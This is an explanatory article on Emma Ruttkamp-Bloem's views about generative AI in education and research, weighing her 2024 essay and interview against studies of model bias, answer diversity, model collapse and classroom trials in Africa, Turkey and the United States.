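# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on generative AI in education and research

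## Who is Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, and what has she said about generative AI?

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a professor at the University of Pretoria, is a South African philosopher of science and technology who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 and 2021 she chaired the group of experts that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. A year after UNESCO's member states adopted it, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and schools and universities have argued ever since about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Ruttkamp-Bloem has publicly discussed its use in education and research only a few times, chiefly in a one-page essay and an interview, both from 2024. In these she worries about what generative AI does to knowledge, and about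 African children who may have no teacher to guide them in using it. She wants students to learn to use it critically.

### From logic to the ethics of AI

Ruttkamp-Bloem started out in logic. According to her biography at the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science (AIPS), her doctoral thesis used mathematical model theory to defend a realist account of scientific theories. Scientific realism is the view that successful theories describe the world at least roughly accurately, including the parts nobody can observe. Model theory is the branch of logic that studies which structures make a given set of formal sentences true. A realist can use it to ask how a theory's statements come to be true of the world.

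She later took up a related question about machines, which rests on the distinction philosophers of science have long made between discovery, the way a scientist arrives at a hypothesis, and justification, the reasons for accepting it. A program that finds patterns in data can obviously help with discovery, but whether its output can also justify a claim is harder to settle, especially when nobody can follow how the program got there. Ruttkamp-Bloem named this among her research topics in University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020), more than two years before ChatGPT. Of her academic themes, it is the closest to the use of generative AI in research. Her other themes at the time included fairness in the use of data, social robots, AI and children, and whether a machine could have anything like morality. The philosophers' directory PhilPeople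 also lists epistemology, the theory of knowledge, among her specialisms.

At the University of Pretoria, she has headed the Department of Philosophy and led the AI ethics group of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), a national network that had nine research groups at six South African universities in 2020. She told the university that year that her constant aim was "to ensure that a voice from Africa is heard" in discussions of the values that should guide science and technology. Her later remarks on chatbots reflect the same concern.

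### The UNESCO Recommendation and the United Nations

The university reported her appointment to COMEST, UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. Its members, 18 at the time, advise UNESCO independently. COMEST had published a preliminary study on the ethics of AI in 2019, and that November UNESCO's General Conference decided to develop an international standard for AI ethics. UNESCO appointed 24 specialists to draft it. They began work in March 2020, and Ruttkamp-Bloem was elected their chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Well before generative AI became a public subject, she said there was no global standard yet because AI had complicated effects on several parts of society, including education, and because countries were unequally prepared for it.

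UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Stefania Giannini, UNESCO's assistant director-general for education, described the vote as unanimous in a statement reproduced by the GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education. The text is soft law, which means that states agreed to it but no court can force them to follow it. Ruttkamp-Bloem acknowledged the limits of such instruments in TUM IEAI's *Reflections on AI* (2024), saying that AI ethics sometimes "can't do for governance what human rights law can do". Her group prepared a draft of the Recommendation, but governments adopted the final text, so its wording is theirs rather than hers. It also predates ChatGPT by a year. Large language models, the systems behind such chatbots, already existed in 2021, but few people outside the field had used one.

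After the adoption she stayed on to help put the Recommendation into practice. She was COMEST's rapporteur in 2022, according to the World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2022), and its chair by April 2024. In 2023 and 2024 she also sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington explains that this body spent nearly a year studying the gaps in international discussion of AI and recommended a scientific panel to supply a common factual basis. The panel now has 40 members, including her Pretoria colleague Professor Vukosi Marivate, whose selection ITWeb's *Prof Vukosi Marivate to serve on global AI panel* (2026) reported in February.

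The sources only partly establish which of these posts she still holds in December 2026. A biography in AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), the programme of an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, lists her as head of department, leader of the CAIR group and chair of COMEST. It also lists a seat on a World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems, which she took up in 2025, and advisory roles, including one at the German software company SAP. Her COMEST membership is the most certain of these. The university had announced a four-year term from 2020, but UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) gives her dates as 2020 to 2027. Those dates do not establish whether she is still chair. Biographies can also be out of date. In September 2025 the page for HCSS's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from a think tank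 in The Hague, still described her as a member of a "newly convened" UN advisory body, though AIES dates her time there to 2023–2024.

### What generative AI is, and why ChatGPT unsettled universities

Much of the AI that people encountered before 2022 sorted things or made predictions about them. For example, a spam filter classifies messages as junk or not, and a bank's system estimates whether a customer will repay a loan. Generative models can also make new material. OECD's *Generative AI in the classroom* (2023) makes the same distinction, citing realistic images, short films and well-structured essays as examples. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the system produces material to match it.

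ChatGPT produces its text with a large language model, a system trained to predict the next word (strictly the next "token", which may be only part of a word) across a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the correct word would have received a slightly higher probability. To compose an answer, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Developers also train the model on examples and ratings of good answers, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions.

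Several of Ruttkamp-Bloem's worries stem from this method. A model tends to pick up the gaps and prejudices of the writing it learned from. Because the basic training rewards likely words, a model can also produce fluent sentences that are false. Newer systems can search the web and run calculations, so they don't rely only on their training text, but the underlying model still learns this way.

The first public version of ChatGPT, which ran on a model called GPT-3.5, came out at the end of November 2022, according to the European Commission's *Generative AI in Education* (2023). The Commission's *Generative AI for School Teachers* (2023) reports that it had more than a million users within a week. The immediate problem for universities was that a marked essay had served as evidence that a student had read the material, thought about it and put it into words, and it is much weaker evidence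 once a chatbot can write it. The 4TU Centre for Engineering Education, a joint centre of the Dutch technical universities, extends the point to reports and written answers. At Rotterdam, Laura Ripoll Gonzalez and Francisca Grommé set out to study what guidance students need, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *AI as a tool for education* describes a generation that takes up such tools easily but has ethical doubts about using them.

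South African universities were no quicker than others to work out how to respond to generative AI. In May 2026, Mail & Guardian's *Fundi Digital Transformation Summit 2026* (2026) reported that AI had caught a number of institutions off guard and that some were still deciding how to use it, while many had begun to draft policies. The article is not a survey and covers an event the newspaper ran with a commercial partner, so it gives only a rough indication of the mood.

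### Her statements from 2023 to 2025

Ruttkamp-Bloem spoke about the Recommendation on 2 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, at a workshop on machine learning in citizen science. Her slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2023), begin with the concentration of AI patents in the United States and China, then turn to the weaknesses of letting companies regulate themselves and the lack of a global standard. These opening slides do not mention generative AI. Slides are weak evidence of a person's views, though, because they contain headings and the speaker gives the argument aloud.

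Her fullest statement came a year later. On 13 March 2024, NORRAG, an education policy network at the Geneva Graduate Institute, launched a collection of short pieces by 29 authors, as described in NORRAG's *An Ethical AI for Equitable Education*. Her contribution takes up one page of NORRAG's *AI and Digital Inequities*, and the network reissued it as a blog post on 29 May. In *Towards Fairness and Justice in AI Education Policymaking*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2024) asks readers to avoid both "hype" and "panic", and to consider generative AI's long-term effects on how people create, check and pass on knowledge. She names dangers for poorer countries in particular and ends with four policy recommendations. This is the best source for her opinions because it is a signed piece she wrote herself on exactly this subject. However, it is an opinion essay of around 700 words in which she reports no data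 of her own and cites only one outside work, so her factual claims need support from elsewhere.

The interview with the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM IEAI) followed within weeks. Howard (2024) announced it on 9 April, in *Reflections on AI with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem out now*, as both a video and a text. It covers AI ethics as a whole, and generative AI comes up in only two of her six answers. In one she doubts the promise that it will transform African education for the better, and in the other she says what academics should teach about it. The interview shows more plainly than the essay how strongly she feels, but it should be read with some care. TUM IEAI notes that it edited the text slightly, and some transcription errors remain. For example, she appears to speak of testing an algorithm for "buyers", where she must have said "bias".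 The published text also has no follow-up questions, so nobody presses her on how likely the harms are or how she knows of them.

In the interview, she also calls principles and values the "what" of AI ethics, and the technical work of testing a system for bias or transparency the "how". As a philosopher, she cares most about the "why", which for her is human agency. She thinks AI should support people's ability to direct their own lives and attain well-being, and that governments and companies have a duty to ensure it does not threaten that ability.

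She built her 2025 keynote at the AIES conference, "The Future of AI Ethics", on the same distinction. In the published abstract, she says that the field produced many abstract principles until about 2020, then turned to technical fixes, and now risks dropping out of debates on responsible AI. She proposes treating ethics as a way of reasoning that helps societies withstand harm from AI and thrive alongside it. The abstract is a reliable guide to her main thesis but not to her arguments for it. It does not mention generative AI or education, but it is the latest dated statement of the outlook from which she judges both.

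The 2024 essay and the two relevant interview answers total little more than a thousand words, and they concern the chatbots of early 2024. The list is not exhaustive, since she also publishes academic papers, which may discuss knowledge and justice at greater length. In these public statements, she mostly gives her conclusions without arguing for them in full. For instance, she says that generated content will reduce the variety of opinions, and gives the reason in a sentence or two.

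Ruttkamp-Bloem's record on this subject is thin, and documents from the institutions she has served are not statements of her own views. The University of Pretoria's *Guidelines for Ethical Governance of Digital Technology*, for example, supports the university's digital strategy for 2023 to 2026, but her post there does not make it her work. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education and research is more closely related to her work because it builds on the Recommendation, as the GCED Clearinghouse notes. But the guidance's minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom is UNESCO's proposal. Ruttkamp-Bloem names no minimum age in her essay and asks only that critical AI awareness enter schools at "appropriate levels". The foreword to the NORRAG collection, by UNESCO official Sobhi Tawil, likewise gives his own views, and NORRAG states that each contribution represents its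 individual author.

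## What harm does she think generative AI does to knowledge?

In her 2024 essay for NORRAG, Ruttkamp-Bloem says generative AI could damage what people know in two ways. It could narrow the range of opinions people encounter, and it could fill the internet with false text that misleads readers and is then used to train later models. Studies published since then support much of what she says about the models, but it is far less clear whether societies are changing as she fears.

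### The argument of the essay

Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that generative AI narrows the range of views people encounter. She writes that the text used to train these models reflects the values of the Global North (broadly, the world's richer countries) and the norms of people who spend a lot of time online. Models repeat the views that dominated when people wrote that text, and as more of what people read comes from models, other opinions become harder to find. She calls the results "monolithic societies" and expects them to push vulnerable groups in the Global South further to the margins. Countries without the computing power and data to build their own models have little defence because they depend on systems that reflect other people's values, which is what she means by data colonisation.

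Ruttkamp-Bloem worries that false AI-generated text contaminates knowledge, making it less reliable for society as a whole, not only for students. Someone posts the text online, readers believe it, and a developer later collects the page as training data.

The two arguments need separate tests, since the variety in a set of answers does not determine whether they are true. The narrowing argument also has a gap near the end. Its early steps are about models, but its conclusion is about people, who also learn from families, teachers and newspapers. Evidence about what a model writes does not show what its readers come to think.

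### Whose views the models repeat

To find the leanings of five of OpenAI's GPT models, Tao and colleagues in 2024 gave them questions from international surveys of values and compared their answers with national averages. The answers came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, some of them Chinese, and survey data from 88 countries. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on a map of cultural values all fell in the half that puts self-expression ahead of economic and physical security, which the researchers read as confirming the Western lean.

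They trust the exact positions much less. In 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%), rewording or repeating the question moved the answer by more than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the instructions could shift a model's position by about the distance between two real countries. The results therefore support the general lean well, but not the claim that a particular model "thinks like" a particular country.

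Advice is closer to what people ask chatbots for. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, the only African country in the study, at 1.85 points. Part of that may come from the method, because a balanced answer scores 3 and so counts as too individualist wherever the local figure is below 3. The models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show, which looks more like an old stereotype than a Western bias.

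McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, looked directly for African ideas in chatbot answers. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the two South African researchers gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot and collected 112 answers. Sixteen were about development, including how African countries can achieve it. None of these mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe, and only one named the economist Dambisa Moyo, a well-known critic of aid. The other 96 answers were stories about characters with different South African names. Characters with Black African names usually faced hardship, while Schalk, an Afrikaner, had a bursary and a timetable for the coming year.

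The study is small, and the researchers interpreted the answers themselves without comparing them with human writing. They also accept that the models can write about African thinkers when asked. Ruttkamp-Bloem therefore goes too far when she writes that dominant views are the "only" ones in generated content. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that users get dominant views unless they ask for something else.

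### How varied the answers are

A model that favours Western views could still give varied answers. To measure variety, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

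Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this less alarming than it sounds. Answers to the same request tend to score as similar even when they express different ideas, with 20% to 32% of such pairs scoring above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. The original study also has no human comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but perhaps people would often choose a river too.

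The most useful test counts claims about the world instead of comparing wording. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, many of them tied to one of 12 countries, and broke the replies into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the diversity of each set as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. Ten equally common claims score 10. If one of them makes up 90% of the total and the other nine split the rest equally, the score is about 1.7.

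Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, so the models have not been narrowing, at least up to 2025. But they all fell short of an ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. Ruttkamp-Bloem's fear is therefore still reasonable if people stop reading web pages and ask a chatbot instead.

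The same study supports her point about whose knowledge counts. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in local languages for eight countries. The claims represented the English version significantly better for five countries and the local version significantly better for none. The comparison covers only languages with very active Wikipedias, which leaves out most African languages. Oddly, when models answered without searching, their claims about Ethiopian topics were more varied than those about most other countries. This may be a good sign, or the models may have made more things up, since the study did not check whether claims were true.

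### Concepts that drop out of use

"Epistemic injustice", a term Miranda Fricker made prominent, means wronging people in their capacity as knowers, for example by ignoring a witness because of her race. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, adds a type he calls generative hermeneutical erasure, where "hermeneutical" refers to making sense of experience. He argues that language models suppress differences between cultures' ways of understanding the world, until some of the concepts people rely on disappear. To show why concepts matter, he recalls that before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women struggled to explain what was wrong with the way men treated them.

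Mollema's main example comes from the Akan people of Ghana, whose concepts include *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, and its answers used neither concept. He argues that erasure threatens whatever a culture does not share with others, while shared knowledge, such as taking an umbrella when it looks like rain, is safe because it is common.

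This seems right about where the danger would be, but it does not show that any knowledge is disappearing. Akan concepts would be lost only if Akan people stopped using them, and an English encyclopedia would probably leave them out too. Zahra, Sk. and Chung share the worry that reliance on AI could displace communities' own knowledge in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), but they call it a hypothesis for future research. The same caution should apply to "monolithic societies".

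### Generated text as training data

The contamination argument has grown stronger since 2024, at least regarding the volume of AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 with two detection programs and corrected for the programs' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share is now rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. It ranges from 11.6% on the sites best connected to the rest of the web to 27.5% on the most obscure ones. The study did not examine whether the pages were accurate, and its total includes pages that people wrote and then edited with AI, so these figures do not establish that generated content is "polluting" the internet, as Ruttkamp-Bloem puts it.

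Developers gather much of their training text from the web, so new models will learn partly from the output of old ones. This can cause damage known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in 2024 in which they trained models on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that rare events vanished from the later models and their behaviour narrowed.

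Rare things disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. For example, if a regional usage appears in 1% of texts and a developer takes a random sample of 100, the chance that none of them contains it is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn the usage or pass it on to a model trained on its output. With 1,000 texts, the risk falls to about 1 in 23,000, though anything rare enough can still be lost.

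Model collapse, a term she does not use in the essay, can happen even if none of those texts is false, so it supports the narrowing argument at least as much as the contamination argument. It would first remove whatever was scarce in the training data, and McKenna and Tshuma say that African scholarship is scarce there.

How serious the problem becomes depends on whether generated text replaces human text or is added to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when generated data fully replaces real data, and that the minimum expected error at first grows with the square of the number of generations. Keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise concludes that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, limits the damage. *Quantifying Error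 Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports stable results in an experiment with diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real.

The web is closer to the milder case, because old pages do not vanish when new ones appear. Visokay and colleagues could study pages from 2019 because an archive had kept them, and developers can train on the same archive. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even when old data is kept, avoiding collapse depends on further mathematical conditions. *SynthSentry* (2026) adds that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the whole process, knows which model produced the text, or has labels to check it against. Someone collecting pages from the open web may have none of these advantages.

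Researchers also differ over what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term for any model that does significantly worse than it would have done on the same amount of natural data, so a model could collapse in this sense and still be very good. Wright and colleagues measured rising diversity in the commercial models of 2022 to 2025, which gives no sign of collapse, although the web contained less generated text then than it does now.

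### How often models are wrong

Ruttkamp-Bloem also wants students to understand why generated content is "often shallow or false". Models have become much more capable since she wrote that. How often the leading models of 2026 state falsehoods depends heavily on the questions they are asked, so no single error rate describes them.

SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that OpenAI released in October 2024, shows the difficulty. OpenAI chose its 4,326 short questions partly because GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o struggled with them, so an error rate on this test would exaggerate how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. But the test could also understate errors for African users. Zahra and colleagues found 128 questions about Colombia, of which 117 are about when a municipality was founded and come from one contributor. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.41% of the test concerns the Global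 South, so a model could do very well on it and still be unreliable about Malawi.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of earlier tests, gives some reason to expect this. It reports that models recall facts about the Global North accurately but omit or invent comparable facts about under-represented regions. For instance, they rank American holidays by popularity quite well but do substantially worse with events in Sub-Saharan Africa. If this still holds for current models, false answers are most common where readers have the fewest other sources to check them against.

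Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that even reliable answers do harm, because people who can count on a correct result have less reason to understand why it is correct. Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026), in *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, extend this to institutions and fear that universities will become "epistemic consumers" of knowledge that technology companies shape, instead of producing their own. Both works are theoretical. People have long relied on doctors and encyclopedias without following the reasoning, and Hila accepts such reliance as long as they keep checking that the source deserves it.

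### The case for wider access

Ruttkamp-Bloem herself raises the objection that chatbots bring knowledge to people who had little of it. She describes, but does not resolve, a "central tension" between the power of digital technology to open up knowledge and its tendency to entrench existing inequalities. She suggests that people from the Global South may understand this tension best.

The reply is strongest for pupils who otherwise have poor sources. Wright and colleagues compare chatbots with 40 web pages, but a pupil with one outdated textbook would not have read those pages. Even a rather Western answer may introduce that pupil to new views. But the range of views across all pupils could still narrow, because each could learn something new from a chatbot and they could end up with more similar opinions than before.

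The models can also give better answers than they do by default. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country in the request brought later GPT models closer to local values for 71–81% of countries, though a Western lean remained. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. But Mollema observes that users have to press for other views, and must know something about the subject to do so. A student who has never heard of Samir Amin, for example, is unlikely to ask what he thought about development.

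## What does she want schools and universities to do?

Ruttkamp-Bloem wants schools and universities to teach students to use generative AI critically, and she warns against adopting it under pressure. Trials in Africa and Turkey mostly support her view that pupils need guidance, although some of that guidance can be built into the software. She has published little on cheating beyond an appeal to honesty and integrity.

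### Pressure, access and digital poverty

When TUM IEAI asked her in 2024 for the biggest misconception about AI, she said many people think it has reached human level or soon will, and that everyone, including academics, is under some compulsion to engage with it. She called this "exceptionally dangerous" and gave African education as her example. She often hears that generative AI will improve it, but she expects change that is not necessarily for the better, because people in rural areas may have no access to the apps and children may have no teacher to guide them when the answers are poor.

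The first part of this is out of date. The strongest models of late 2026 have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is no longer clearly wrong to think AI is near human level in such fields. Her points about access and guidance still hold, because a better model doesn't help a pupil who can't get online, and a pupil can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

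In her essay, Ruttkamp-Bloem treats access as a problem for whole countries. She describes digital poverty as a country's lack of the computing power and data it needs to make "appropriate digital progress". The interview is about access in villages and schools, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. A government could pay for a foreign chatbot in every classroom and still be unable to build its own. Pupils would then have access, but the country would be more dependent on foreign systems.

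### Do pupils need a teacher's guidance?

The World Bank ran a trial in Nigeria in which pupils used a chatbot with a good deal of guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-week programme, held in nine public schools in Benin City in mid-2024. Pupils of about 15 stayed after school for up to twelve 90-minute English sessions, working in pairs at a shared computer with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Their teachers, who had three days of training, warned them at the start that the chatbot could make things up, gave them an opening prompt for each topic and walked around to keep everyone on task. The prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply hand over answers.

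The researchers drew lots among pupils who had volunteered. Those who won a place later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The headline figure of 0.31 also covers questions about AI and digital skills, which pupils in the programme had more chance to learn. In the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work, the gain was 0.21. The World Bank team equates the English result with a year and a half of ordinary schooling, but this partly reflects how little pupils learn in an ordinary year (about 0.16 standard deviations on the same conversion).

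The result is less solid than it looks from these numbers. Only 422 of the 657 pupils who won a place took the final test, as did only 337 of the 671 who did not win one. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the possibility that different kinds of pupils had dropped out of the two groups. But the overall gain halved to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reproduced every exhibit, so the remaining doubts are about the study's design, not its calculations.

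The main gap for Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument is that the control group had no extra sessions, so the trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the teachers or of up to 18 additional hours of English. De Simone and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination. They doubt that the teachers' time alone explains it, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. The trial is good evidence that guided use can work, but it cannot show that unguided use fails, because nobody used Copilot unsupervised. It also does little to ease concerns about access. The researchers picked schools that had computer labs, and even there the power and the internet often went down. Pupils from better-off homes gained more, and for many of the poorer ones this was among their first experiences with a computer.

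The evidence that unguided use can do harm comes from a trial in Turkey, in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2025. The trial took place at one large school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of direct answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

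During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The researchers then took the chatbots away and tested everyone. Pupils who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that they had relied on the chatbot as a "crutch". KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the GPT Tutor group matched the control group's test scores.

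This trial supports Ruttkamp-Bloem's fear about children left alone with a chatbot, but it complicates her remedy. Teachers can put some guidance into the software beforehand, which could matter a great deal where teachers are scarce. But in the trial this guidance only prevented harm, and pupils learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

A more recent African trial combined both kinds of guidance. In *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026) studied 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. They asked teachers in half the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others. Far fewer pupils dropped out than in the Nigerian trial. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers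 record their trials, 1,637 took the final test. The result calls for some caution because Google was testing its own product, although the team had registered its plan beforehand. As in Nigeria, every group had a teacher.

The best evidence against her comes from older students. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some of 210 American undergraduates ordinary ChatGPT, with no training or safeguards, while they spent 35 minutes learning a new topic and writing an essay on it. Those students scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test without AI right afterwards, and 0.27 higher a week later. They mostly asked for explanations, and only 16% had ChatGPT draft text. College students who want to understand something may therefore use ChatGPT well without training or safeguards. Ruttkamp-Bloem's warning in the interview was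 about children, who have had less practice at studying, and the Turkish result suggests she was right to worry about them.

### The values in her essay and the advice that follows

Her recommendations are based on three groups of values. The social values are equity, human agency and the interconnectedness of all people. The human rights values are privacy, transparency and accountability, and the research values are honesty and integrity. She does not derive each recommendation from a particular value, but most of the connections are easy to see.

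She proposes impact assessments to find out what each region needs before its people can take a meaningful part in generative AI, probably out of concern for equity. She leaves open who should carry them out and what they should measure. The Nigerian trial suggests some questions, such as whether schools have working computers and reliable power. Universities have quite different needs from a village school with no internet connection, and what they lack may be rules. None of Kenya's public universities had a written AI policy in July 2025, according to Semafor's *African universities risk being left behind in AI era* (2025), yet nearly 63% of Kenyan students in one survey had used generative AI for their studies.

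Critical AI awareness takes up more of the essay than anything else. She wants students to understand why the output can be shallow or false, roughly how the models work, and where their biases come from. She also wants them to discuss the technology's effects on society, and quotes a list of topics from Goodlad and Baker that includes the carbon footprint of cloud computing. In the interview with TUM IEAI, she said academics should help to "unpack" racial discrimination in generated answers. She thinks it is unfair to leave such questions to engineers, and that people in the humanities must learn how the technology works. For example, a class could repeat McKenna and Tshuma's search for African thinkers in a chatbot's answers.

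She also asks for training so that teachers and researchers can make "proper use" of generative AI. A second Turkish trial shows why training matters. In spring 2025, researchers gave a ChatGPT-based assistant to some of 193 teachers at a chain of private schools, who used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* that pupils' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Average achievement did not change, but it dropped among pupils whose teachers already had weaker results, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise the assistant's output and weaker ones use it unchanged, though the researchers did not observe any lessons. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial did not compare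 AI use with no AI use. Still, a teacher's presence may not be enough of a safeguard, because the teacher may also be relying on a chatbot.

Her last piece of teaching advice is that students should stay engaged enough to appreciate what the writing process does for their "overall cognitive evolution". Presumably she means that a writer has to settle on a claim, find reasons for it and notice where those reasons fail, and that a student who submits a generated essay skips this work. She gives the idea half a sentence and no evidence. The mathematics trial in Turkey supports it only by analogy. Contractor and Reyes found that students with ChatGPT spent 10% less time drafting and still learned more about their topic, so drafting is evidently not the only way to learn from an essay assignment. But their tests used multiple-choice questions about the topic, which cannot show whether the students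 had become better at building an argument.

### Academic integrity as honesty about knowledge

In her essay, Ruttkamp-Bloem lists integrity with honesty as a value of research, whereas universities tend to discuss academic integrity as a problem of cheating. The corresponding task for universities is to teach students why "robust and trustworthy knowledge production, validation and communication" is worth the effort. On this view, a student essay is a small piece of research. A student who passes off generated text as her own gains an unfair mark and also vouches for claims she may never have checked.

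Neither the essay nor the interview mentions plagiarism penalties, AI detectors or a duty to disclose AI use, and no other public statement by her on these topics has been found. She may have discussed them in a talk or a recording, such as the RegulatingAI Podcast's 53-minute *UNESCO's AI Ethics Framework Ft. Prof. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2025), though the main points its makers list are about policy, responsible development and AI in decision-making.

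Her own university, the University of Pretoria, had to give more specific advice, and sooner. Its *Guide for ChatGPT usage in teaching and learning* came out in April 2023, almost a year before her essay. Some of the advice is very close to hers. The university told lecturers to explain how ChatGPT produces its text and to discuss its biases and environmental impact openly. It also suggested an exercise in which students hand in a ChatGPT version of the assignment with a critique and their own final version. But the university was much more enthusiastic about ChatGPT than she is. It recommended ChatGPT to students as a free tutor available day and night, and to lecturers as an "objective and consistent" marker of essays. To keep students honest, it relied mainly on its existing plagiarism declaration, and it mentioned that software to identify AI text was on the way.

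Within a month the student newspaper had found a furious law student, whom Marais and Nkehli (2023) call Roxanne in *ChatGPT in education*. She had worked hard on an essay and got 68%, while a friend who used ChatGPT got 60%. She said she got 30% in an online test that friends who had not studied passed with ChatGPT's answers. The department then replaced a take-home essay with a test on campus, which added to the workload of a student taking eight modules. Lesedi Ngubeni, chief justice of the Constitutional Tribunal, assured the newspaper that Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, would detect AI use immediately.

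This was too optimistic, because a plagiarism checker looks for matches with existing text and a chatbot's essay can be entirely new. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that Charne Lavery, who teaches English at Pretoria, had read essays by 800 second-year students around that time and repeatedly noticed the same bland tone and perfect structure. Turnitin passed most of the essays. Her estimate that 70% to 80% were at least partly AI-generated is an experienced reader's impression, not a measurement.

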